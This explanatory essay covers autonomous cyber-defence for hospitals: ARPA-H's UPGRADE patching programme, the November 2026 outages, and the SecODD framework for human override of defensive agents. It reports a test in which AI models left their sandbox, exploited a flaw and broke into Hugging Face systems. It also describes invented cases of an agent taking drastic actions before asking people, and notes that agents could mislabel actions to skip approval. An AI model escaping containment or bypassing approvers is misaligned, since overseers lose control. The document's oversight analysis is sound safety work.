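A hospital has thousands of machines that it can't casually stop, and many of them contain known security flaws. In May 2024 the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) launched Universal Patching and Remediation for Autonomous Defense (UPGRADE), a programme to find and fix such flaws before anyone exploits them. ARPA-H said it would invest more than $50 million in the programme.

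ARPA-H's *UPGRADE Questions and Answers* says the programme covers flaws in devices now in hospitals but not attacks already under way. UPGRADE therefore does not need to respond within seconds, so the most common objection to asking a person first, that it is too slow, does not apply.

### Sixteen months to install a patch

According to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE* page, makers of consumer products often patch a weakness in days or weeks, while health care technology can take more than a year to patch at scale. *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (Hodson, 2026) gives an average of 491 days for critical security updates to hospital equipment. That figure comes from the think tank IFP and is probably less exact than it looks, but it is consistent with ARPA-H's "over a year".

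Much of the delay comes from the variety of equipment. Andrew Carney, who manages UPGRADE, told Hurley in *A pro explains how to UPGRADE patch management in healthcare* that even when a vendor has approved a patch, a hospital may have no evidence that the patch will work with its mix of devices from other vendors. Someone may also have to walk to each device to install the patch. If a hospital has 5,000 devices and each needs twenty minutes, a single round of patches takes almost 1,700 hours, or most of a working year for one technician.

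Hospital IT departments are short of staff, and clinicians can rarely spare a machine for long. According to Siemens Healthineers, a maker of medical equipment, clinical staff also delay updates because they fear the updates will disrupt their work. That fear seems reasonable, since an antivirus scan interfered with a heart monitor in 2016. Some devices have no patch to install, because they stay in use for decades and their makers stop supporting them.

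ARPA-H wants to cut the time between finding a flaw and safely installing a fix to a matter of days. It divided the work into four parts: a platform that helps a hospital choose and install fixes, digital copies of hospital equipment, software that finds flaws automatically, and software that creates fixes for them.

### One pump, from flaw to fix

ARPA-H's *Module Announcement; Universal PatchinG and Remediation for Autonomous DEfense (UPGRADE)* (2024) names infusion pumps among the equipment it wants to protect. Suppose one model of pump has a flaw that lets an attacker crash it by sending an overlong network message. (The pump is hypothetical, but the steps follow the plans of ARPA-H and its teams.)

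The process starts with a digital twin, a software copy of the pump that runs on an ordinary computer. Detection software sends the copy different malformed messages until one crashes it. The ping sweep that set a robot arm swinging could do no harm here, because no patient or motor is attached to the copy. People still have to choose which devices to copy, and ARPA-H expects the teams to need manufacturers' permission for some.

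The platform then looks for a remedy. ARPA-H wants it to prioritise patches and settings the manufacturer already supplies, and to use other solutions for any remaining risk. If the pump's maker offers nothing, the platform might generate a patch that rejects overlong messages, or propose switching off a network feature the hospital doesn't use.

It could also filter the pump's traffic without changing the pump itself. Galois' *UPGRADE* page describes Mitigation Guard, a small plug-in device that the American research company is developing with Kry10. It sits on the network in front of a vulnerable machine and blocks malicious messages. A nurse or technician could presumably undo this by unplugging the device, which is much easier than rolling back firmware. But the device is a form of intrusion prevention, so it could also block a legitimate message, such as a change to a prescription.

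Next, the platform tries each remedy on the copy of the pump and on a model of the surrounding hospital, which Carney calls a "gym". Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project to protect medical devices* (2026) describes a version of this model that will imitate how staff use each device and estimate how patching it would affect patient care.

The most important human decision comes after these tests. In Vanderbilt's design, people see each remedy's expected effects on a dashboard before giving final approval. They can refuse a patch that looks too risky or choose the plug-in filter instead.

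Somebody then has to choose when to install the patch. Siemens Healthineers is building a simulation that uses medical records to model how patients and staff move through a hospital. It should suggest which systems to patch first and when, and what other equipment or staff could cover for them in the meantime. The project concentrates on departments such as imaging and laboratories, where one scanner may be booked all day. Pumps should be easier to schedule, because a hospital can patch the ones in the storeroom first, though a nurse would still need to confirm that nobody is about to use them.

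The plans for the last step, installation, are less definite. ARPA-H referred to "automated patch deployment" in its launch announcement, but a month later Carney said that UPGRADE would "ideally" assist with deployment.

### Autonomous or semi-autonomous?

ARPA-H describes the programme as both "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous". Its name includes "autonomous", and on the programme's web page ARPA-H envisions "an autonomous cyber-threat solution". In the call for proposals that Hurley quotes, the agency asked for a "semi-autonomous" platform. Carney said in the same interview, "People will be the deciders." Galois calls its project "semi-automated security".

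UPGRADE is better described as semi-autonomous. It would be at Level 2 on the scale that Shahriar and colleagues used, because people approve the critical steps. It would be a full defensive agent only if a hospital let it install fixes without human approval.

Having a person approve each remedy adds little delay. An hour's review would add an hour to a process that now takes more than a year and that ARPA-H hopes to shorten to days. The number of approvals could be a bigger problem. A platform that proposed 50 remedies a day, each needing 15 minutes of thought, would create 12.5 hours of work a day. Yet ARPA-H promised to protect hospitals "without requiring additional personnel or manual effort." A hospital would have to hire approvers, let the software install the safest fixes without approval, or accept that people will approve remedies they haven't properly read.

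### Ten teams and up to $43 million

ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* lists ten lead organisations and an initial commitment of up to $43 million.

| Lead organisation | Main task |
|---|---|
| Aarno Labs | Generate fixes automatically and prove mathematically that they have certain properties |
| Galois | Address flaws by modifying existing devices and networks |
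| Georgia Institute of Technology | Build a platform to find, track and fix flaws, using emulated devices |
| Hawksbill | Model how expert hackers think, to improve detection |
| HRL | Detect flaws by imitating hackers' workflows, using biometric data to check the method |
| Northeastern University | Build digital twins of a whole hospital's devices |
| Red Balloon Security | Make medical device software easier to analyse |
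| Siemens Healthineers | Choose which fixes to install and when |
| Trail of Bits | Use AI to create and check several remedies for each flaw |
| Vanderbilt University | Build a platform connected to digital twins |

Northeastern University says its project has a budget of up to $19 million. In the first twelve months, the team plans to emulate and protect at least 1,500 pieces of hospital equipment. Many of those could be the same model, so the number of different models would be a better measure of progress. The project's partners include large teaching hospitals and a rural health centre. This mix matters because small hospitals may have older equipment and hardly any security staff. Vanderbilt's project has up to $7 million, and Siemens Healthineers (2026) has $6.9 million for its first phase.

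According to ARPA-H (2024), UPGRADE is a three-year programme in two phases, and only teams that perform well enough in the first advance to the second. The teams' announcements describe aims and budgets but don't report how many flaws their software has fixed or how many devices its fixes have broken.

STR's Automated Medical device Patching project was part of DIGIHEALS, an earlier ARPA-H programme. The company's *AMdP* page reports that the project's tools helped to discover critical flaws in the Contec CMS8000, a patient monitor that many hospitals use. The discovery led the FDA to issue a safety communication. This is good evidence that such tools can find serious flaws in real medical equipment, but not that they can repair those flaws.

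### Finding a flaw and fixing it

AI seems to be worse at repairing flaws than at exploiting them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes Justin Cappos, a computer security professor at New York University, as saying that AI is "not quite as good at creating patches for bugs". The Hack The Box matches also suggest this, since more than half of the teams whose AI defender fixed a flaw also lost some availability.

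ARPA-H has also worked with DARPA, the US defence research agency, on the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize competition to secure open-source software used in critical infrastructure. The competition is closer to UPGRADE's task than the matches were, because it involves repairing programs. But open-source code is public, and makers of infusion pumps usually keep their code private, so a system's success rate in the competition would probably overstate how well it would do on a pump.

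Without the source code, a team has only the compiled program, the machine instructions that the pump's processor runs. ARPA-H's *Patchestry* page describes a Trail of Bits tool that lets programmers who know the common language C fix a compiled program without special training, even if the original vendor is gone. A programmer can then repair a pump that nobody supports any more, but may not have the maker's tests or be able to ask the engineers why the code was written that way.

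### A patch that passes its tests

A patch can remove a flaw and pass every software test but still change how much fluid an infusion pump delivers to a patient. Suppose the pump's program runs in a loop that should take 10 milliseconds and moves the motor one small step each time. The patch adds a check on incoming messages, which stretches the loop to 11 milliseconds. The program still gives the right answer to every test, but the motor takes fewer steps an hour. A pump set to 5 millilitres an hour delivers about 4.5, and over a day the patient receives 109 millilitres instead of 120. A well-designed pump would avoid this by timing its motor with a separate clock, but a programmer working from the compiled program might not know whether this one does.

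Patches can also change the dose directly. Imagine that, to stop overlong messages, the patch cuts every number to four characters. A rate of 2.5 comes through intact, so a test using ordinary adult doses would pass. A rate of 0.015 becomes 0.01, and a patient on a very small dose gets a third less of the drug. (Both examples are illustrations.)

Digital copies may miss the first kind of error. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE Questions and Answers* says that "the physical behavior of a device does not need to be emulated", because the programme focuses on software. This spares teams the huge job of modelling every motor and valve in a hospital, but a copy without a motor can't show that the motor has slowed down. ARPA-H does allow teams to include simulated patients, which could help if the simulation tracks how much of a drug reaches the patient and when.

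Vanderbilt University plans to use large language models to assemble copies of devices from user manuals and public source code. This could be the only practical way to cover thousands of device types. However, a manual describes what a pump should do, and security flaws are usually places where the pump does something different. A copy built mainly from the manual could lack the real pump's flaws and contain flaws the real pump doesn't have.

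Galois instead learns its model by listening passively to the live network, which avoids the danger of probing old devices. It can then check mathematically that a proposed change preserves the behaviour it has recorded. This is a strong guarantee about the model. But if the hospital had no power cut while Galois was listening, the model may not include the messages that pumps send when they switch to batteries, and a filter based on it could block those messages during the next power cut.

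A simple physical test would catch some errors that the copies miss. Before anyone approves a patch for the whole hospital, a technician could install it on one spare pump, run the pump into a beaker for a day and weigh the fluid. In the first example, the beaker would hold about 11 grams too little fluid. To catch the second error, the technician would have to repeat the test at the smallest doses the hospital uses. This takes a few days and a set of scales, which is worthwhile if the alternative is to discover the error in patients.

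### Who may change a pump's software

In the pacemaker case, Abbott wrote the new firmware and the FDA approved it before any patient received it. UPGRADE could let someone other than the manufacturer write a patch, and the rules are less suited to that.

Galois says that current FDA regulations require a slow and expensive approval before anyone updates a medical device. This probably overstates the burden, because the FDA generally lets manufacturers issue routine security fixes without reviewing each one first. A change that could affect how the device treats a patient may need that review, and the pump examples suggest that such changes can be hard to distinguish from routine fixes.

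According to Galois, the FDA is moving towards predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer uses such a plan to describe future changes and how it will test them, so that it can make them later without asking the FDA again. This could suit automatic patching if the plan covered a narrow type of fix, such as rejecting malformed messages without touching the dose calculation, and required a test with a real pump. It is less suitable for a flaw that needs a kind of repair nobody foresaw. It also doesn't help with a pump whose maker has gone out of business, since nobody is left to write the plan.

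Even if the rules allowed a hospital to install its own patch, Galois warns that the patch might be incompatible with the manufacturer's next update. The hospital would then have to remove its patch before every official update or stop taking them. Using the manufacturer's patches first avoids this problem and leaves the decision with the people who know the pump best. Where the manufacturer offers no patch, a filter outside the pump is usually the better first choice. It leaves the pump's software as the FDA last reviewed it and avoids some of the argument over who is liable if a hospital's own patch injures someone.

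### The outages of November 2026

Hospitals have good reason to patch faster. In October 2026, *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety*, a post from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, listed timely patching among the practices that reduce risk the most. A month later, however, rushed patching led to a run of failures in other industries.

Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The NSA lost an internal network that it uses for classified communications. The agency said this happened "during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, had caused some systems to "not come back up". AI had recently helped to find these flaws, which were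 widespread. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same cause. DiMolfetta's (2026) *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* reports that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November.

The evidence that patching caused the other outages is weaker. *AI May Be Breaking Everything* (Gil, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report that the NSA and Wall Street executives told members of Congress that fixes for AI-discovered flaws were to blame. A congressional official told the newspaper, "They’re trying to push through a lot of patches all at once". But JPMorgan publicly described its problem as a software bug, Apple blamed an internal update, and neither said it had been fixing a security flaw.

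Clayton told a congressional hearing that the outages were unrelated to one another. Representative James Walkinshaw replied that they were no coincidence, because everyone was "frantically patching systems" (Starks, 2026, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*). Both could be right, since one organisation's faulty patch need not affect another's systems, but pressure to patch quickly can make failures more common everywhere.

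Microsoft traced its outage to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI was not the cause. The defect had therefore been in place for weeks or months before it did serious harm. A hospital that tested a fix for ten days and then monitored it for another ten might well have missed such a defect.

None of the people in these accounts recommends patching more slowly. Representative Jim Himes told Starks that the "breakneck pace" might cause more frequent outages but was vital for security. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe a Google report that attackers now use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Once a pump's maker publishes a fix, each hospital that waits is therefore at greater risk than before. Clayton and other officials said they had seen no sign of attackers exploiting the time that patching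 takes. That is reassuring about November, but it is weak evidence of what attackers will do next year.

### How long to test a fix

A hospital should go on testing as long as another day of it prevents more harm than another day of exposure is likely to cause. Let b be the amount by which one more day of testing reduces the chance of installing a harmful fault, and let a be the chance that someone exploits the unpatched flaw during that day. With L_fault and L_attack for the harm from each, another day is worthwhile when

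b × L_fault > a × L_attack

Suppose an attack and a faulty patch would do equal harm, and a, the daily chance of attack, is 0.01%. The first day of testing cuts the chance of a harmful fault from 5% to 2%, and the second cuts it to 1.5%, so both days are easily worth it. Waiting ten days adds only about 0.1% to the risk of attack, but waiting 491 days adds almost 5%, about the same as the risk of installing the patch untested. If attackers start using the flaw and a rises to 1%, each day of waiting adds about 1 percentage point of risk. The first day of testing is still worthwhile because it removes 3 points, but the second removes only half a point, so the hospital should install the patch after one day.

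These numbers are invented, and a real hospital would struggle to estimate any of them. Even so, sixteen months looks far too long, and most of it is presumably spent waiting rather than testing. With these figures, skipping even the first day of testing makes sense only if the chance of an attack that day is above 3%, as it might be once attackers are using the flaw widely. The harm from a faulty patch grows with the number of pumps that receive it together, so the hospital should patch a few first even when it is in a hurry.

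The number of fixes a hospital can test may matter more than how long each test takes. If AI finds 20 flaws a week in a hospital's equipment and the staff can test five fixes, the backlog grows by 15 a week, or 780 a year. Digital copies could help a lot, because a hospital can rent more computing power and test many fixes at once. The day-long beaker test would then become the bottleneck. A hospital could reserve it for patches to machines that move, deliver drugs or keep someone breathing, and rely on the digital copy for a printer. Hospitals with the same model of pump could also share one set of results if their pumps run the same software version.

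For the most dangerous flaws, a hospital can put a network filter in front of the pump on the first day and install the patch once it has been tested. The filter needs testing too, but a mistake in it should be quicker to undo than a mistake in the patch, and a pump that doesn't depend on the network can keep delivering the drug in the meantime.

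## Designs for human override

A hospital that installs patches through UPGRADE would have hours or days to ask a person first. An agent responding to an attack in progress may have seconds, so its owner has to arrange in advance how somebody could override it. Overriding the agent means preventing, stopping or reversing its action in time to matter. Whether this is possible depends on the agent's design, who is on call, and whether their instructions can reach the agent.

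In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) propose rules for when a defensive agent may act alone and a way to measure whether anyone could have stopped it. They work at South Korea's National Security Research Institute and Soongsil University.

### Rules borrowed from self-driving cars

The maker of a self-driving car specifies the conditions in which the car may drive itself, such as motorways in daylight. Engineers call this the operational design domain. Kang and colleagues define a similar domain for a defensive agent, made up of permitted combinations of assets, times, data classes and responses:

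domain ⊆ assets × times × data classes × responses

The owner permits only some of the possible combinations of action, machine and conditions. In the paper's example of an office network, an owner could let the agent isolate a test computer at any hour but a payroll server only while staff are supervising.

| Dimension | Allowed | Not allowed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Test computers and accounts | Live administrator roles, services customers use | Two people must approve |
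| Times | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases, change freezes | The agent only advises if its information about changes is missing or out of date |
| Data | Public, internal | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets | Someone must give explicit permission in advance |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one computer | Cancel credentials across the organisation | The owner loses its due-care status |

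An emergency rule can temporarily expand what the agent is allowed to do. For example, the agent might isolate a live server that is normally off limits if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent check has shown that the system is trustworthy. This is practical, but it gives attackers a reason to fake those signs, because the agent would then have more power for them to misuse.

Within the domain, the agent is always in one of four control states. In the advisory state, it proposes an action and a person decides. In the reversible state, it acts alone, but only if the action can be undone within a set time. For example, it may quarantine a single computer if the quarantine can be lifted within minutes. In the high-impact state, it may take serious actions that the owner authorised in advance, and a person must review them afterwards. In the halt state, the agent is suspended and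 has almost no authority. Alarms, human overrides and failed software updates can move it between states.

### The chance that somebody can step in

Organisations often claim to have a human in the loop without checking whether that person could intervene. Kang and colleagues replace the claim with P_int, the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within the time allowed. P_int varies with the agent's control state and over time. An organisation estimates it from records of how fast staff acknowledged alerts, whether the override channel was working and who was on call, and can add results from drills. In the paper's audit, human oversight passes only if at least 95% of overrides arrive within the time allowed.

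This is the most useful idea in the paper, because it turns a vague assurance into a test that an organisation can fail. But to show with 95% confidence that P_int is at least 0.95, an organisation would need 59 successful drills in a row, more than one a week for a year. Drills on Tuesday afternoons are also weak evidence for Sunday at 3 a.m., so the organisation needs a separate estimate for nights. If P_int is 0.95 by day and 0.4 at night, the owner could restrict high-impact actions to the daytime, but attackers often strike at night, as Stryker's did.

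Records from quiet months can also overstate P_int. Suppose, for illustration, that an alert reaches the right person 98% of the time, that person understands it in time in 90% of cases, and the override command gets through in 95%. If these are independent, P_int is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.84. If an attacker has disrupted the network and the command gets through only 30% of the time, P_int falls to 0.26. The organisation should therefore run some drills with the network switched off.

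Overriding may be unwise even when P_int is high. Kott argues that a hurried supervisor can make fast decisions worse, and that argument applies equally when the supervisor is easy to reach.

### Two false alarms and a score

Kang and colleagues combine these ideas into a score, L, for how strongly an incident points to a failure by the organisation that deployed the agent:

L = α × [action outside the domain] + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × [due-care conditions violated]

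Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. Policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. The seven due-care conditions include a written domain, independent testing, tamper-evident logs and regular rehearsals of override and rollback. The score organises the evidence after an incident but does not set damages.

The paper applies the method to two invented incidents. In one, an agent sees a critical server renaming large numbers of files, which is typical of ransomware. It isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes an account that the server's software uses. But the renaming was part of an approved data migration, and the agent has cut off a service that customers depend on. The action falls outside the domain because the domain did not account for the migration. The logs, the human override and the rollback all pass the audit.

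In the other incident, maintenance leaves a clock slightly wrong. Many organisations use one-time login codes that depend on the time, so legitimate codes start to fail. The agent mistakes the burst of failures for an attack with stolen passwords and cancels credentials across the whole organisation. It escalates to a person only after locking everybody out, so the override fails the audit and does not protect the domain.

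With invented weights of α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, no γ term, and invented values of 0.95 and 0.2 for P_int, the scores are:

- migration: 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.515
- lockout: 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.74

The order seems right, since nobody had a real chance to prevent the lockout. But leaving out γ favours the second organisation, because the lockout appears to violate a due-care condition that requires human review of high-impact actions within the time allowed. With γ = 0.2, that organisation's score would be 0.94.

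The migration case also passes the audit too easily. Kang and colleagues class the agent's response as reversible, but their example of a high-impact action is freezing a software account on a critical system. To pass on human oversight, the audit requires a record that two people approved any high-impact action, and the scenario includes no such approval. Whoever classifies the actions can therefore decide whether an organisation passes.

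A bigger weakness is that L leaves out the harm an agent causes. An agent that acts inside its domain with P_int at 0.95 scores 0.015 even if it injures someone. The organisation also sets the agent's domain, so it can lower its score by permitting the agent to do more. The requirement for independent testing may discourage this, but someone outside the organisation should also review the domain.

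The proposed remedies are mostly sensible. For the migration, the agent should advise but not act when it lacks information about planned changes, and should need two independent signs of ransomware before isolating anything. The advice-only rule works if the information is visibly out of date, but if nobody entered the migration in the calendar, the agent can't tell that day from one with no migration. For the lockout, Kang and colleagues would take organisation-wide cancellation away from the agent and require approval from both the security supervisor and the person responsible for accounts. If a clock is wrong or maintenance is under way, the agent would stop acting on its own authority, and milder measures such as limiting the rate of login attempts would take over. An attacker who could disturb the clock might use this rule to weaken the defence, so the milder measures need to work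 without the agent.

### What a machine adds

For their evaluation, Kang and colleagues reasoned through the two scenarios, both about office systems, and did not measure a working security team. For machinery, the domain would need to include at least three more kinds of information: the phase of the machine's physical work, whether people are nearby, and the safe state for that situation.

An agent defending a hypothetical robot that lifts patients out of bed may restart the robot or install firmware when it is docked and nobody is within reach. When the robot is rolling empty down a corridor, the agent may stop it. When the robot is holding a patient, its safe state is to keep the patient steady or lower them slowly, so the agent may block network traffic the robot doesn't need but must not cut power to the motors. If a nurse is standing beside the docked robot, even a restart should wait,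 because the arms might move.

Four kinds of asset, three kinds of time, three data classes and five responses make 180 combinations, and adding four physical phases, each with or without people nearby, raises the total to 1,440. No hospital will think carefully about each one, so the agent should raise an alert and take no other action in any combination that the owner has not explicitly allowed.

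The agent also needs a trustworthy source for this information. If the robot reports its own phase over the network, an intruder could make it report "docked" while it is holding a patient. A separately wired weight sensor would be harder to fool. If that sensor stops responding, the agent should assume the robot is holding someone.

The time allowed for an override also has to depend on how soon the machine's failure would cause harm. A balancing robot that loses power may fall in less than a second, so P_int is practically zero however good the staff are. A patient whose ventilator stops has a few minutes, and a refrigerator full of vaccines may have hours. Owners can sometimes gain time by setting alarms to go off earlier. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) suggests doing this at unstaffed sites to allow for the time it takes someone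 to respond. If a tank warms by 2°C a minute and a technician needs 20 minutes to arrive, the alarm has to sound at least 40°C below the danger point. A margin that large would cause many false alarms, which may be a reason to let software take a mild action first.

### Six designs compared

An owner can combine several kinds of override, and each suits a different amount of time.

| Design | Response time it needs | What it prevents | How it fails |
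|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Long enough to reach and brief someone while the attack continues | A wrong action, before it does any harm | Nobody answers, or the approver says yes out of habit |
| Veto during a delay | Shorter than the delay | A wrong action that someone notices | Silence counts as consent |
| Two-person approval | Long enough for the slower person to answer | One person's mistake, or one stolen account | The second person relies on the first, or an attacker has both accounts |
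| Alert-only list | Fast enough for a person to handle the attack | Automatic action against listed machines | The attack continues, or the list is out of date |
| Rehearsed rollback | Shorter than the time the machine can be out of action | A long outage | It can't undo physical harm, and may bring back a flaw |
| Hard-wired emergency stop | Seconds, with someone close by | Further action by the agent or the machine | Nobody is there, or stopping is itself dangerous |

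**Approval before action** gives the most control if the approver has time to think. The main danger is that the approver starts saying yes out of habit. If an approver handles 40 requests a shift and one in 200 is wrong, a bad request turns up once every five shifts, after the approver has said yes to about 200 good ones. Response-time records would not reveal the problem, since someone who approves everything instantly would have very good response times. An owner can test for it by inserting fake requests that the approver should refuse and counting how many are approved.

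Kang and colleagues want the agent's request for human approval to show which assets the action affects, how uncertain the agent is, what the consequences would be and whether a rollback is available. If the action affects a physical machine, the request should also show whether a person depends on that machine. Some of this information should come from a source other than the agent, because a compromised agent could write a convincing request. A nurse who looks at a medical pump is a good independent source.

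Sending people fewer requests would also make them less likely to approve each one out of habit. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) proposes a system with two opposed decision policies, one quick to respond to threats and one conservative. Disagreement between them helps determine when the system should call a person. This is a reasonable way to choose cases for human review, although two policies trained on the same data may make the same mistake and therefore agree.

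Zhang and colleagues report that the system wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless activity in a public dataset of attacks on connected devices, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier methods, and that 99.7% of its alarms were correct. If all the published rates describe the same test, attacks must have made up about 86% of the test data. Attacks are far rarer on a real network. At the 10 million events a day in the earlier example, a 1.8% rate would produce about 180,000 false alarms a day, or two a second, and a person could review very few of them.

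**A veto during a delay** lets the agent act if nobody answers. Under the earlier threshold rule, an owner can often treat silence as approval for a laptop, but the agent should usually need explicit approval for a bedside device. The delay must be long enough for someone to notice the warning and short enough for the agent to act before the attack finishes.

Two-person approval reduces mistakes if the two people check separately. If each would miss 20% of bad requests, both miss only 4%. But if the second person assumes that the first has checked, the rate stays close to 20%. Requiring two people also makes approval slower and less certain. If each answers within ten minutes 90% of the time, both do so only 81% of the time. Owners should require two people to start a drastic action but let any one qualified person stop it, because a mistaken stop is usually easier to correct than a mistaken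 wipe. That reasoning doesn't hold for machines where stopping the agent is dangerous.

**An alert-only list** names machines that the agent may monitor but not change. It is the simplest protection for a ventilator, and it works even when nobody is awake. Industry already does something similar with antivirus software. Stouffer and colleagues advise owners to work out which control files it should not scan during production, because a scan might make the system malfunction. Listed machines get no automatic defence, however, and an attacker who obtains the list learns which machines those are. The list must be stored where the agent can't edit it. An alert-only list would not have prevented the crashes caused by CrowdStrike's faulty file, because those crashes were not a defensive action by the software.

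**A rehearsed rollback** limits how long an agent's mistake lasts. Under SecODD, each plan has to specify the order of recovery, the systems it depends on and how staff will check the result. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act alone until someone tests the rollback again. This rule deserves wide adoption because it takes away authority before an accident. If a pump can be out of use for only ten minutes and the last rehearsal took 25, quarantining that pump is not reversible, even if the software labels it that way.

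The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* similarly asks for ways to stop an agent and "restore the last known safe state". For software, that can mean returning to an earlier version, but a machine's last safe state may no longer be safe. If a robot has picked up a patient since then, returning its joints to their earlier positions would drop the patient.

### A stop the agent cannot reach

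**A hard-wired emergency stop** uses its own circuit, like the red button on a factory machine, so neither the agent nor an intruder on the network can disable it by sending a command. Owners need to decide what the button stops. Cutting the agent's connection to a robot leaves the robot working but undefended, while cutting the robot's power stops it even if it is holding a patient. Many machines would be safer with two separate, clearly labelled buttons.

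Physical separation matters more as agents become more capable. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, described a test in which OpenAI's models left their intended environment to complete a hacking benchmark. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in software OpenAI hosted, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. The test shows that a software barrier can contain a flaw that a capable agent finds before the barrier's owner does. It doesn't show what a product would do in a hospital, because OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

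The stop also has to deal with unfinished work. If someone halts an agent halfway through reflashing a pump, the pump may not start again, so the separate device that installs the firmware should finish or undo the current step and accept no new ones. Staff also need a list of the agent's existing quarantines that they can read without the agent, so that they can decide which to lift. Lifting them all at once could release a real attack, but leaving them all in place could keep a harmless machine cut off for hours.

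An override that travels over a compromised network may fail when staff need it. Kang and colleagues require at least two independent channels for halting an agent. A web console and an office phone may not be independent, because one attack could cut off both if they share a network. Stouffer and colleagues recommend backup plans in case radio, phone or email fails during an incident. For a machine that can hurt someone within minutes, one channel should be a switch that staff can walk to. A remote pumping station with no staff can't meet that requirement, so it is a poor place to give an agent drastic powers.

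### What governments ask for

Official guidance mostly favours human control over serious actions, but it leaves unclear whether a defensive agent may ever disconnect or stop a machine without asking.

In their advice on monitoring, Stouffer and colleagues list intrusion prevention alongside intrusion detection as a tool that can raise alarms, but they don't discuss there what happens when it blocks something. They warn that some OT systems may be too sensitive for automated monitoring, especially if it involves active scanning, and tell owners to consider how a network sensor behaves when it fails. In their advice on response, they accept that containing an attack may mean shutting down a process or cutting communications. They suggest that owners of sites without permanent staff may need a way to limit the damage until someone arrives, such as remote shutdown, but they don't specify there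 whether a person or software should give the order.

CISA and ASD's ACSC are more cautious in their voluntary December 2025 principles. They advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and ask owners to set points at which control returns to ordinary automation or manual operation. Where AI changes a machine's control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or independent sensors to bring in a person. They warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, which would make a manual override worthless.

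The principles don't settle whether a defensive agent exercises "active control". An agent that changes a valve's setting clearly does, but one that cuts the valve controller's network connection is harder to classify, because it leaves the setting alone yet may stop an operator from closing the valve. The agencies mention autonomous defence of OT among the uses of AI on business networks but don't explain which actions it may take. They also prefer designs that send data out of the industrial network and give the AI no lasting way back in. This protects well against a takeover, but if an owner follows the advice strictly, an agent running outside the plant can only issue warnings.

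In May 2026, six agencies from five countries published guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The guidance calls for human approval before any high-impact action, and for designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need it. Otherwise, the agent could describe a shutdown as routine and proceed without approval. Actions that the guidance would send to a person include resetting systems and deleting critical records. It also recommends classifying actions by their likely impact and reversibility, and regularly testing whether an agent can bypass its human approvers.

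The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice rules out an agent that can quarantine a ventilator, and probably one that can quarantine a hospital's main server. Yet in July the Australian Signals Directorate wrote that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It advised starting with lower-risk uses and expanding an agent's autonomy as confidence grows. The two positions are compatible if the agencies meant low-risk tasks as a starting point. The May guidance also recommends giving agents more access and autonomy in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand and when to cut back, but it doesn't specify what results would justify an expansion.

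The documents also give little specific guidance on agents that defend factory robots. The May guidance concerns office IT and refers readers to the December principles for governing AI in OT. Those principles cover agents, but their detailed examples are about predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

The advice to stop and ask a person when uncertain is also harder to apply to defensive agents than to most software. Stopping a travel-booking agent only delays the booking, but an attack continues while a defensive agent waits, and an attacker can deliberately create uncertainty to make it stop. SecODD has the same problem when it returns an agent to the advisory state. A better default for many machines would be to keep a mild, approved restriction in place, such as blocking new remote logins, while the agent waits for an answer.

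The sources disagree most sharply about whether an owner can approve actions in advance. SecODD's high-impact state lets an agent take serious actions that the owner has already authorised and that people review afterwards, although the paper elsewhere requires two people to approve some of them. The May guidance requires "prior human approval" but doesn't specify whether approving a whole class of actions would count. If it does, the hospital that scheduled hourly antivirus scans had given prior approval for the scan that interrupted a heart procedure. Until the agencies settle this, a cautious owner could give an agent standing permission to block connections that a machine doesn't need, but require a person to decide each time before the agent stops or reflashes a machine that someone is using.

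## Who may act and who answers for the damage

Owners can decide in advance what a defensive agent may do to their own machines. But attackers hijack other people's machines and gather them into botnets, networks of infected devices that they control remotely and use to attack others or conceal their activity. A defender can sometimes repair or disable those devices over the internet, but needs somebody's permission. If the defender's action causes damage, somebody has to pay for it, whether or not the defender had permission.

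### A vigilante against insecure devices

In late 2016, a botnet called Mirai used poorly secured internet-connected devices to flood several victims with traffic. An anonymous programmer known as "The Janit0r" wrote BrickerBot to keep such devices out of attackers' hands. The software broke into insecure devices and permanently disabled many of them by overwriting their firmware. The Janit0r claimed to have disabled 10 million devices by December 2017, according to *BrickerBot*, an analysis by the American security company F5. F5 could not confirm the claim. It had noticed a lull in attacks on such devices that year but lacked the data to attribute it to BrickerBot.

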